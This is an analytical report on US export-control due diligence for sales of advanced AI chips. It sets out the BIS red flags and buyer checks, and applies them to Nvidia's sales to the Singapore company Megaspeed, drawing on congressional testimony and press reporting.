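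BIS's other rules suggest that it states a wider duty explicitly when it wants to impose one. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out procedures for foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and for the firms that package and test them. That rule requires the manufacturer to check the designer. In January 2026, BIS also made know-your-customer procedures a condition of licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China. Neither rule created a general duty for Nvidia to investigate a customer in Singapore.

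The last entry on BIS's list of red flags comes closest to a duty to ask. It applies only to a seller who already knows that a foreign party to the sale has an owner on the Entity List, or certain other restricted owners. That seller has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership" by them. BIS added the entry in September 2025, after the date when Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the entry until 10 January 2027.

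In practice, a seller of advanced chips has to find out who the buyer's ultimate parent is, because the need for a licence can depend on it. Law firms advise sellers to do this. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, for example, says that screening for advanced computing sales should include procedures to identify the parent company and its headquarters before shipment. The advice is sensible, and a seller who ignores it is taking a risk. Someone defending Geraghty could reply that the distinctions above therefore matter little for advanced chips, but a precaution against liability is still different from a legal duty to investigate.

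BIS guidance now treats it as a red flag when "the ultimate owner or user of the items is uncertain", in particular for goods where the seller would typically have this information, such as advanced computing items. For these goods, not knowing can itself trigger the duty to ask. A chip seller that can't tell who owns a company ordering thousands of H100s has a red flag to resolve, whereas a seller of office chairs can ignore who owns its customer.

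The November 2026 rule further supports Geraghty, at least for current sales. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that chip exporters are "required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", which is nearly Geraghty's own wording. They must do this, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, to comply with the new control on rented computing power. But the rule took effect more than a year after Nvidia says its sales to Megaspeed ended, and the licence requirement it refers to still depends on knowledge.

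Geraghty's sentence is therefore wrong as a general account of export law, but close to right about bulk sales of advanced chips to a buyer whose owners are unclear. His headline, that Nvidia "had to know" who was buying, is too strong even for those sales, because a seller can ask good questions, receive plausible lies and ship without having knowledge. How thorough the questions must be depends on the seller. In 2004 BIS proposed to expect more from a manufacturer negotiating a special order in an industry it knew well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. BIS did not adopt that text, but the comparison is reasonable, and Nvidia looks much more like the manufacturer when it sells directly to a data-centre company.

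Whether Nvidia could have known about the diversion depends on which red flags it saw and what it did about them. Huang's defenders say nobody at the company could have known, and the guidance supports them if Nvidia saw no red flags. But if it saw several and didn't ask about them, that claim is no defence, because asking might have revealed the diversion.

### What Huang said Nvidia believed

In his written testimony to the Senate, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He was stating his own belief about what Nvidia believed. Witnesses often hedge like this when they can't vouch for everyone in a large company, and it isn't evidence that he was hiding anything. But Nvidia could still have broken the law even if his statement was true.

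The legal standard for knowledge is lower than belief. A compliance officer who thinks there is a 70% chance that a customer is diverting servers, but hopes for an innocent explanation, might honestly say she hasn't made up her mind about whether the customer is doing it. Under BIS's 2004 reading of "high probability", she has knowledge, and a court could well agree. A company that had deliberately avoided finding out could also truthfully say it hadn't made up its mind, since it would have formed no belief either way.

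Huang's sentence also covers only diversion to China. If Nvidia knew that a buyer's ultimate parent was in Beijing, it could have needed a licence to sell that buyer H100s even if the chips never left Singapore. Nothing public shows that Nvidia made such a sale to Megaspeed, but his sentence would not rule it out.

A statement closer to the law would be that nobody at Nvidia whose knowledge counts as the company's was aware of a high probability of diversion, and that nobody ignored or avoided the facts. Huang may not be able to say this about a company of Nvidia's size. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott said that the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That is the right thing to investigate for the rules that depend on knowledge. What Huang could remember in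 December 2026 is poor evidence of what his staff knew when they approved a shipment in 2024.

Nvidia's own files may contain better evidence. Huang told the senators that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. If this team examined Megaspeed before the sales, its files should show what worried the team and what answers it accepted. They could be Nvidia's best defence, or they could show that someone at the company was aware of a high probability of diversion and Nvidia shipped anyway.

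## How a seller checks a buyer of advanced chips

BIS has published two lists of red flags and a set of recommended checks, but no checklist that clears a seller who completes it. A compliance team like Nvidia's has to turn this material into its own procedure. The general list, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, covers every kind of goods. Its first 12 entries are decades old, and in December 2024 BIS added several that suit sales of advanced chips. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, has 11 red flags and seven recommended checks. BIS meant the checks mainly for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power.

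Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, so it had the chip guidance for only the last few weeks of those sales. This is a partial excuse at best, because the general list already covered buyers with little business background and orders that don't fit the buyer's needs.

Part 762 of the EAR also requires the seller to keep contracts, letters, notes and other records of an export for at least five years. A seller that writes a report on a customer must keep that too, though Part 762 doesn't require it to write one. Nvidia must therefore keep its records of any export it made in November 2023 until at least November 2028.

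### Screening names and addresses

The seller starts with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties. These include the Entity List, the Treasury's list of people and companies under sanctions, and the State Department's list of those barred from the arms trade. A careful seller searches it for the names of the buyer, the end user, the freight company and the buyer's owners and directors. An Entity List match means the seller needs a licence, while a sanctions match usually rules out the deal.

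The seller needs to search for the buyer's street address, former names and name in its original script as well as its current English name, because a company can change its name in a day. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer's address matches or resembles that of a listed party. A shared address may be a coincidence in a large office tower, but a shared suite is much harder to explain that way.

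Another red flag is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. BIS considers this especially worrying if the seller used to supply the listed company with similar goods. Checking the managers would expose a listed company that has started again under a new name with the same engineers, which a search for the company's name would miss.

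The seller should save the dated results and, for any near match, a note explaining why the listed party is someone else. It should also repeat the search before each shipment, because the lists change. Even a thorough search finds only parties the government has already identified. If Nvidia is right that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, a search of that list would not have flagged Megaspeed while Nvidia was supplying it.

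### Tracing the ultimate parent

The seller then asks the buyer for a chart of its owners and checks each level in the official company registers. If the Singapore register lists a Hong Kong company as the shareholder, the seller looks up that company in the Hong Kong register, and continues until it finds a company with no parent.

BIS lists it as a red flag if the seller cannot tell whether the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or if the buyer refuses to say. But BIS does not specify which documents are sufficient proof. Company register extracts and audited accounts are better evidence than the buyer's own ownership chart, because the buyer would also have had to deceive the registry or the auditor to falsify them.

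Offshore holding companies are the hardest part of the check. The Cayman Islands, for example, do not publish companies' shareholder registers, so the seller has to ask the buyer for a certified copy. Even a genuine copy names only the legal holder of the shares, who may be holding them for someone else. A false ownership chart might therefore end with one Singaporean businessman who has no visible means of paying for servers worth tens of millions of dollars.

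The seller should also ask where the buyer's money comes from. A loan from a Chinese bank does not make a Singaporean buyer Chinese-owned, but if a company in Shanghai is paying for the servers, choosing the staff and planning to use all the computing power, the seller has good reason to doubt the buyer's ownership chart. The seller should keep the chart, the extracts and a note of any level of ownership it could not confirm.

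### Buyers that listed companies own

Ownership can also matter because of the Entity List. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes BIS's long-standing policy as applying its controls only to companies and addresses it has explicitly listed. A listed company's subsidiary did not automatically face the same restrictions, so it was an obvious way for its owner to get goods the owner could not buy itself.

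BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricts any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (BIS 2025). During trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. It later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force in December 2026.

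If the rule returns, sellers will have to add up the stakes of all the listed owners. Kharon, a company that sells data on ownership and sanctions, gives an example in which two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third. Together they own 50%, so the third company is restricted. The calculation starts afresh at each level, so if the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too, even though the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25%.

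The rule counts ownership rather than control. A listed company with a 49% stake in the buyer and the right to choose its board would not trigger the automatic restriction, although BIS regards a large minority stake as a red flag. A seller that knows the buyer has a listed owner but can't establish the percentage would need a licence to go ahead.

The suspension probably matters less for advanced chips than for other goods. If the buyer's ultimate parent is a listed company in Beijing, the seller already needs a licence under the headquarters test. The suspension still leaves a gap for buyers such as a joint venture half-owned by listed Chinese companies, with no clear ultimate parent. Even then, according to Kharon, BIS has warned that using a subsidiary as a front for a listed company would probably break the rules.

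### Asking about the use and the site

BIS suggests that the seller ask whether the customer will use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. If the customer plans to resell, the seller should get the next buyer's name and address. The seller should also ask where the servers will be delivered and where they will be installed, which may be different places.

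Several red flags concern addresses. One is a home address given as the only site for an order too large for personal use. Another is an end user whose address belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. A third is a freight company listed as the final destination. A registered address of this kind proves little, since many real businesses register at their lawyers' offices. But an honest data-centre company should be able to name the building, the operator and the room where its servers will run.

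A seller can also check the buyer's website. BIS warns about companies with little or no online presence, and about suspicious differences between the English and non-English versions of a site. If the English pages describe a Singaporean cloud provider and the Chinese pages advertise computing power to developers in Shenzhen, the seller should ask about those developers.

A seller should ask a buyer that rents out computing power whether any of its users has its headquarters in China. It is a red flag if the buyer cannot affirm that none does. The seller should ask even if the buyer has signed the written statement that BIS recommends, because that statement covers only access for training AI models. A buyer whose Chinese customers only run finished models could truthfully sign it and still raise the red flag.

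A buyer could give a persuasive false answer by naming a real data centre where it has rented no space, or far too little. An address and photographs of the building can't rule this out, so the seller needs the operator to confirm how much space the buyer has rented. The seller should also keep the buyer's answers in writing, including any that changed during the negotiations.

### Checking that the building can run the servers

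BIS recommends that the seller get a written statement from the data centre saying that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building can run the type of server ordered. It is a red flag if the data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.

The seller can check the power with simple arithmetic. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so an order for 100 such servers needs

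100 × 10.2 kW = 1,020 kW

or about one megawatt, before any electricity for cooling. If the buyer has rented only 100 kilowatts, it can run nine servers at full power. It may have an innocent explanation for the other 91, such as a second building due to open in March, but then it should be able to produce the lease and the electricity contract for that building.

The statement should cover the capacity available to this buyer, not just the building's total capacity. A data centre with a five-megawatt supply might truthfully say it can run the servers even when other tenants already use all five megawatts. Two buyers could also claim the same empty room. BIS describes site visits as best practice and accepts independent, certified auditors as an alternative. A visit before delivery can show whether the room exists and has power, but not whether the servers will stay there.

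BIS says that data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers merit additional scrutiny, because they could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models. Ten megawatts can run roughly 980 of these servers, which hold about 7,800 H100s. Checking that a buyer has enough power may help a seller detect a plan to move the servers elsewhere, but it does not show whether the buyer will rent them to Chinese companies.

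### Getting the answers in writing

BIS recommends that the seller tell the customer, before doing business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and would need a licence for listed destinations such as China. This is easy to do and makes it harder for the customer to claim later that it didn't know.

The seller should also seek a signed certification that names the parties, the end user and the intended use. The customer should promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS suggests including the locations of the headquarters and ultimate parent, the installation address, a list of the goods, and a commitment to follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to later buyers. It also suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence. Sellers that already use their own forms can keep them.

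A certification is only the customer's own statement, but BIS allows the seller to repeat it in the seller's export documents unless red flags require the seller to verify it. The signature also identifies a person who can be asked to account for a lie. The certification therefore protects an honest seller reasonably well, but it does much less to stop a dishonest buyer, who has little reason to avoid another false statement.

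The seller still has to read the form for errors. BIS's examples include a business that does not match the goods and a phone number from a different country than the customer's supposed location. A customer's refusal to sign part of the form may be a red flag, and a seller that lets an important customer skip that part should record the reason.

### Resolving the red flags

By this stage the seller may have found several red flags, and BIS gives no formula for weighing them. The table lists some that often apply to chip sales, with examples of explanations the seller might hear and evidence it might ask for. BIS has not promised to accept either.

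| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer first bought advanced chips after October 2022, or has bought far more since then | Demand for AI computing has grown | Contracts with its own customers and a loan from an established lender |
| The buyer offers cash for a purchase that would normally need financing | It has a wealthy investor | Proof of where the money came from, checked against the ownership chart |
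| The buyer declines routine installation or training | It has its own engineers | A call with the engineers and details of servers they already run |
| The buyer does not know what the chips can do | A purchasing agent placed the order | Technical plans from the company that will use them |
| The delivery date is vague | The building is unfinished | A construction schedule and an electricity contract |

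The first row applies to many honest companies. The controls began just before the boom in generative AI, so most companies that have since started renting out AI chips would raise this flag. BIS also recommends checking whether the buyer was founded after that month. A recent founding date is weak evidence of diversion, and a seller that refused every young company would lose much of the market. But if a young company's owner is also uncertain and its data centre has no power, an innocent explanation is much less convincing.

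Evidence from outside the buyer is usually more reliable than another assurance from its sales contact. If the buyer says that its parent company will guarantee the debt, for example, the seller can check with the parent's bank. The file should show who noticed the red flag, what the buyer said, what confirmed it and who approved the sale. Writing only "resolved" would do little to help the seller if investigators later found the servers in China.

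### Selling, refusing or applying for a licence

A seller that has explained every red flag can ship, or apply for a licence if it needs one because of the destination or the buyer's parent company. If a red flag remains, the seller can refuse the order or apply for a licence anyway. As BIS explained in January 2025, it can also request an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the rules apply to the case.

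Refusing a doubtful order is often the simplest choice legally, but also the one that loses the seller the most money. In 2024 a seller with doubts about a Singaporean buyer could lose the order to a competitor that had noticed no warning signs and could ship immediately. The red-flag guidance does not require a seller that refuses an order to report the buyer, so the buyer can try another supplier with a more convincing account. Most sales to Singapore now need a licence, so the new supplier would also have to apply for one, unless the buyer can pass as American-owned.

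The seller should record each decision and the reasons for it. This is especially important when someone overrules the compliance team, because the file would show that the company had the warning before it shipped.

### Checks that the rules require

BIS has built checks into its rules for some transactions. The rule for chip foundries took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. A foundry that makes certain advanced logic chips must presume they fall under 3A090.a and need a licence, even if the designer says they are less powerful. BIS explained that some customers may misrepresent a chip's performance, and that a foundry may be unable to work out the true figure from the design.

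The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on a list of companies approved by the US government, if an approved packaging company vouches for the number of transistors in the finished product, or if the designer qualifies as "authorized". For authorized designers, the foundry must complete a know-your-customer form and report to BIS every quarter. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it matches an entry on the screening lists, and general warning signs such as overpayment. Any unresolved "yes" on the form counts as a red flag.

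Nvidia was among the 33 designers that BIS initially approved, so it is a trusted customer of the foundry under this rule. The rule is still in force, but in November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the changes affect designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

The conditions for selling H200s to China are more relevant to Nvidia's business. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed export license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The buyer must be in China or Macau, and the chips must ship from the United States. The H200 qualifies, since its TPP is about the same as the H100's.

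To get this treatment, the exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's own know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have an ultimate parent there. It must describe the physical security at the site, confirm that the chips are not for military use, and have an independent US laboratory test each shipment, for which sampling is enough. BIS presumes denial for applications without the required certification. The summary of the November 2026 rule includes no change to these conditions, so they appear to still be in force.

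These conditions weaken Huang's answer to Senator Kim that the users of rented chips are hard to identify because they are not Nvidia's customers. BIS expects an H200 exporter to get the users' names from its customer. But this requirement applies only to a particular kind of licence application, and it did not apply when Nvidia sold H100s to Singapore in 2024. It also does not cover a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for which BIS would still presume denial of a licence.

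The Bureau of Industry and Security has required due diligence from chip exporters since November 2026, and the requirement also applies to foundries and data centres. It covers control as well as ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau, so identifying the buyer's ultimate parent is not enough. A Chinese investor with a minority stake and a veto over the buyer's decisions could matter even if the parent company is Singaporean.

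Banks have a much more general duty to identify their customers. Under Treasury rules required by the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a bank must collect and verify a new customer's identifying details whether or not anything looks suspicious. When a company first opens an account, the bank must generally also identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. Banks must also report many suspicious transactions to the government. Export controls are less demanding even for banks, since BIS (2024) only recommends that they give heavy weight to a customer's presence on its lists. A bank that skips the identity checks breaks the law even if the customer is honest, but in 2024 a seller could generally ship H100s legally to an honest Singaporean-owned company without asking who owned it.

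## The checks applied to one customer, Megaspeed

On 2 December 2026, the day after Jensen Huang's interview, two House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath. He said Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed in 2023 and found no red flags, and that he had blocked sales to it in October 2025, four months after the date Nvidia and the US government had given for the end of sales. If he is right, Nvidia may have kept supplying Megaspeed for months after Commerce asked for its sales records.

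### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company with facilities in Malaysia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had split off from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, in 2023. A committee aide questioning Teter about Nvidia's review said that ownership of Megaspeed had passed to an apparent shell company only days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Shell companies have no real business of their own. People set them up for ordinary tax and legal reasons, and also to hide who owns something.

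The aide's description fits a shell owned by either a Chinese company or one person. If 7Road or another Chinese company still owned Megaspeed through the shell, every unlicensed sale of H100-class chips to Megaspeed from 17 November 2023 onward was a potential violation. If one person owned the shell, the shell itself may have been the ultimate parent, and whether those sales were potential violations would depend on where it had its headquarters.

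The evidence about who ran the company is better. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and as one of its "key controllers". She was a Hong Kong resident and not based in Singapore. Her role did not by itself trigger the headquarters test, but a seller who knew that the person in charge lived outside Singapore had reason to ask where Megaspeed's real headquarters was.

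### What Megaspeed bought

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives the most useful estimate of Megaspeed's purchases: $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That comes to about $34,000 to $35,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a data-centre chip and its share of the server. The estimate covers what Megaspeed acquired, whether the hardware is still in Malaysia or went on to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that the US government has not said how much of this Megaspeed bought before Nvidia cut it off.

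In The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia*, $7.5 billion is the value of the chips that the two Huangs' rapport allegedly made easier to ship. That is $2.7 billion more than the highest estimate of Megaspeed's purchases, so the figure would have to include other buyers or other deals. It can't be the amount Megaspeed diverted to China, even if Megaspeed had sent every chip it owned there.

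A third, larger figure comes from internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters. They cover 110 contracts, approved in 2024 and 2025, for transactions worth $13.3 billion, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). Some approved contracts may not have led to deliveries, and the total counts the same servers twice if Megaspeed signed one contract to buy them and another to resell them or rent them out. The records are therefore compatible with purchases of under $5 billion.

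Those records also include $3.6 billion of deposits by a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and an $804 million order from a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The order was for GB300s, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. BIS put Inspur's parent group on the Entity List in March 2023. Nvidia responded to the report by saying that its policy is to comply with the law.

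Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The amount is close to the value of the Inspur-linked order, and both figures may cover largely the same servers, though this is a guess. The imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because Megaspeed could have bought the servers from someone who already had them.

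### What the 2023 review found

The aide who described the shell company also told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when Nvidia reviewed it. Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags". He had not taken part in the review, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

His answer leaves open whether the reviewers knew about the shell company and the missing revenue. If they noticed both, asked about them and received a convincing explanation, Nvidia did roughly what BIS recommends. If they never looked, the review was poor, but carelessness alone probably doesn't amount to knowledge. Nvidia's position is worst if someone noticed, decided not to ask and approved the customer anyway.

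The lack of revenue was weak evidence on its own. A neocloud cannot rent out chips before it buys them, so a new one usually has no sales. But having little or no business background was on BIS's general list long before 2023, and a company without revenue must get the money for its servers from somewhere. The natural next step was to ask who was paying, and the answer would have led back to the shell's owner.

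Megaspeed had just left a Chinese group, so a change of owner was the obvious thing to check, and one made only days before a review is easy to find in a company register. If the review took place before the headquarters test took effect, the reviewers had less reason to trace the parent company, but Nvidia would have needed to know who the parent was for every later order of H100-class chips.

### What Nvidia learned later

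Commerce and Justice published their account of the case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) quotes the statement. Teter's testimony gives part of Nvidia's account. The table also draws on Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) and on Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting.

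| Date | Event | What Nvidia knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Unclear | The Business Times |
| Late 2024 | Commerce checks on chips already shipped to Megaspeed | Nvidia knew of the checks, but it is unclear from when | Inquisitr |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs start investigating Megaspeed and other companies | Senior executives discussed a Singapore investigation at a meeting in 2025 | Ministry of Home Affairs |
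| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia received the request | The Business Times |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed, and Singapore police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport | Unclear | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the US government | Teter does not confirm this date | The Business Times |
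| August 2025 | Teter contacts the investigators | Nvidia knew that an investigation was under way | Public Trust Tracker |
| October 2025 | Teter orders a block on sales | His own decision | Inquisitr |
| 16 November 2026 | The US government confirms a criminal investigation, led by Justice | Public | Evertiq |
| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed goes on the Entity List | Public | EconoTimes |

The two dates for the end of sales may be compatible. Teter said he was "only sure that we did it in October", so Nvidia could have stopped shipping in June and formally blocked sales later. But he also testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have read it in the press. This is odd, because Nvidia itself has said it stopped all sales in June.

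If Nvidia did sell to Megaspeed between June and October, those sales would be the hardest to defend on the facts. By then Nvidia had BIS's detailed guidance on chip diversion and the request for records, and its executives probably knew about the Singapore investigation. Nvidia could make the legal argument that the headquarters test was in doubt during those months, but that would not help if it knew the chips were going on to China.

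### The red flags one by one

A search of the Entity List would have found nothing, which is the strongest point in Nvidia's defence. The search would have revealed the link to Inspur only if Megaspeed had named its suppliers.

If the aide's description is accurate, Megaspeed's ownership was unclear from the start. BIS did not explicitly name unclear ownership as a red flag for advanced chips until later, but the headquarters test already required knowing the owner from November 2023. Nvidia's only public answer on ownership is Teter's statement about the review.

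Megaspeed also started buying advanced chips after October 2022 and then bought a great many. Nvidia could see this from its own sales, at least for the chips it sold directly. This buying pattern means little by itself, as with other neoclouds.

The size of the orders mattered more, because Megaspeed needed somewhere to run the servers. If all 136,000 GPUs were H100s in servers of eight, they would fill 17,000 servers and draw

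17,000 × 10.2 kW = 173,400 kW

or about 173 megawatts at full power, before cooling. That is some 17 times the level at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny of a data centre. Blackwell servers typically need even more. Megaspeed may well have had the power, but Nvidia should be able to show how it checked.

Nvidia made some site visits, but Teter said that its staff had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed, and that he could not rule out small-scale diversion or diversion after the checks. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticises him for indicating that, in 2025, he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The licence requirement has no minimum quantity, so Nvidia had to ask where the chips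 were, even though 50 would be less than 0.04% of Megaspeed's reported total and a few missing items in a large inventory can be a counting error.

Chinese customers and Chinese money were another warning sign. The Alibaba unit's deposits equal about three-quarters of the estimated cost of all Megaspeed's hardware. They might have been payments for computing power that Alibaba planned to rent outside China. The rules at the time treated such rentals much more leniently. No public evidence shows that Nvidia saw records of the deposits. Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed how it was paying for the servers and who would use them, and the answer to either question might have revealed Alibaba's involvement.

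Singapore's government says that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were trying to establish whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. This route is normal for a company with data centres in Malaysia. It is suspicious only if the declared destination is false, and Singapore has not announced a conclusion about whether it was.

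Teter testified that nobody had raised a concern about diversion, and that he still didn't think he knew of any by Megaspeed. Officials also inspect honest buyers, so their checks in late 2024 could have been routine. The request for records of direct and indirect sales is harder to see as routine, particularly once Nvidia knew about the Singapore investigation.

The clearest red flag came in October 2025, when Nvidia's staff tried to inspect a Megaspeed facility in Malaysia. According to Teter, Megaspeed said that Nvidia's staff could not open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Teter didn't need to decide whether this was true, because he wanted his staff to see everything. When they couldn't, he blocked Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, as BIS's guidance recommends when a seller can't resolve a red flag.

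However, Nvidia did not automatically tell all its server makers about the block, and it did not tell the US government. The red-flag guidance did not require it to tell either of them. But Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows the server maker will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips. The block does little to prevent that if the server makers don't know about it.

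Other red flags, such as vague delivery dates or a refusal of routine installation, would appear in the files on individual orders.

### Alice Huang's part in the sales

The Information reports that the rapport between the two Huangs, which dates to at least 2023, made the shipments easier. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with her. He testified that nobody at Nvidia knew about the personal relationship, so it could not have affected whether staff told him about the block. The relationship could still have influenced his own decisions, since a chief executive can help a customer without explaining why.

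The best evidence of such help concerns the investigation rather than the sales. In 2025, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer met Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, to discuss the Singapore investigation into her. Teter, who learned of the meeting by email, understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her, Teter said one had to consider the possibility.

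Nvidia's chief executive and two senior colleagues learned from the meeting that the authorities were investigating the person who ran one of their customers, perhaps while that customer could still buy chips. They were not necessarily told that she was diverting any.

Teter said under oath that he told Jensen Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang accepted it without resisting. This helps Huang in one respect, because someone protecting Megaspeed would be expected to resist. But Huang had said under oath a day earlier that he learned of the block "quite a bit later", so at least one of them is wrong about the timing.

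A lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed, according to Stanciuc's report on the later imports. That claim is hard to reconcile with Singapore's description of her as chief executive, chairperson and key controller. Singapore's police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. Nvidia's lawyer may simply have believed a similar account of her role.

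In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the Republican chairmen say there are "real questions" about whether Huang had Nvidia take improper actions for her and Megaspeed. They also question whether Nvidia had basic compliance systems. Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but Teter said sales, finance, legal and shipping shared the responsibility. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, as Huang told the Senate.

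### Megaspeed's defence

Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it operates lawfully. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

A census could help Megaspeed a great deal if the law firm matches each GPU's serial number to the sales records and finds nearly all of the GPUs. A total alone would be much weaker evidence, because Megaspeed could have replaced missing chips with later purchases. Even a full count would not show who has been using the chips over a network. The firm works for Megaspeed, so investigators would want to repeat at least part of the count themselves.

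Singapore's decision on Alice Huang gives the company some support. In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. But Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it did not decide whether anyone broke US law. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

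### How Commerce handled the case

Public Citizen's *TIMELINE*, published on 1 December 2026, accuses Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department of mishandling the scandal. The consumer-advocacy group often criticizes the Trump administration, but some insiders make similar complaints in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. They allege that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the New York Times reported that the Megaspeed case moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

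The delay is the strongest part of the criticism. Commerce began investigating in 2024 but did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, after the scandal became public. Investigators sometimes leave a suspect off the list to avoid alerting it, but that reason became much weaker on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed with its chief executive present. Commerce may have lacked evidence, but the EAR allow a listing on reasonable cause, a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

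Some evidence counts against the insiders' allegations. Commerce did open the investigation, request Nvidia's records and inspect the company. The joint statement says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration. Some of the delay may also have had nothing to do with Commerce. Singapore says that from July 2025 it repeatedly asked US agencies, including Justice and the FBI, for help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro. It received little. The allegations are serious enough to investigate, but the public evidence of slowness is stronger than the evidence of obstruction.

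### Whether an inspection excuses the seller

Nvidia could argue that if inspectors had visited Megaspeed and the US government still hadn't listed it, a private company had no reason to be more suspicious. This argument has some force against a charge of deliberate wrongdoing, but much less as an account of Nvidia's own duties, because the EAR have no exemption for customers that officials have inspected.

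An inspection shows at most that particular servers were in a particular place on one day. To rely on it, Nvidia would also have had to know the result, but the enforcement officials declined to discuss the case with Teter. He did know that the government was investigating, which was a reason for more checks. In a March 2026 letter to Commerce, published on the Senate Banking Committee website, senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks argued that Nvidia's due diligence responsibilities "cannot be waived or outsourced".

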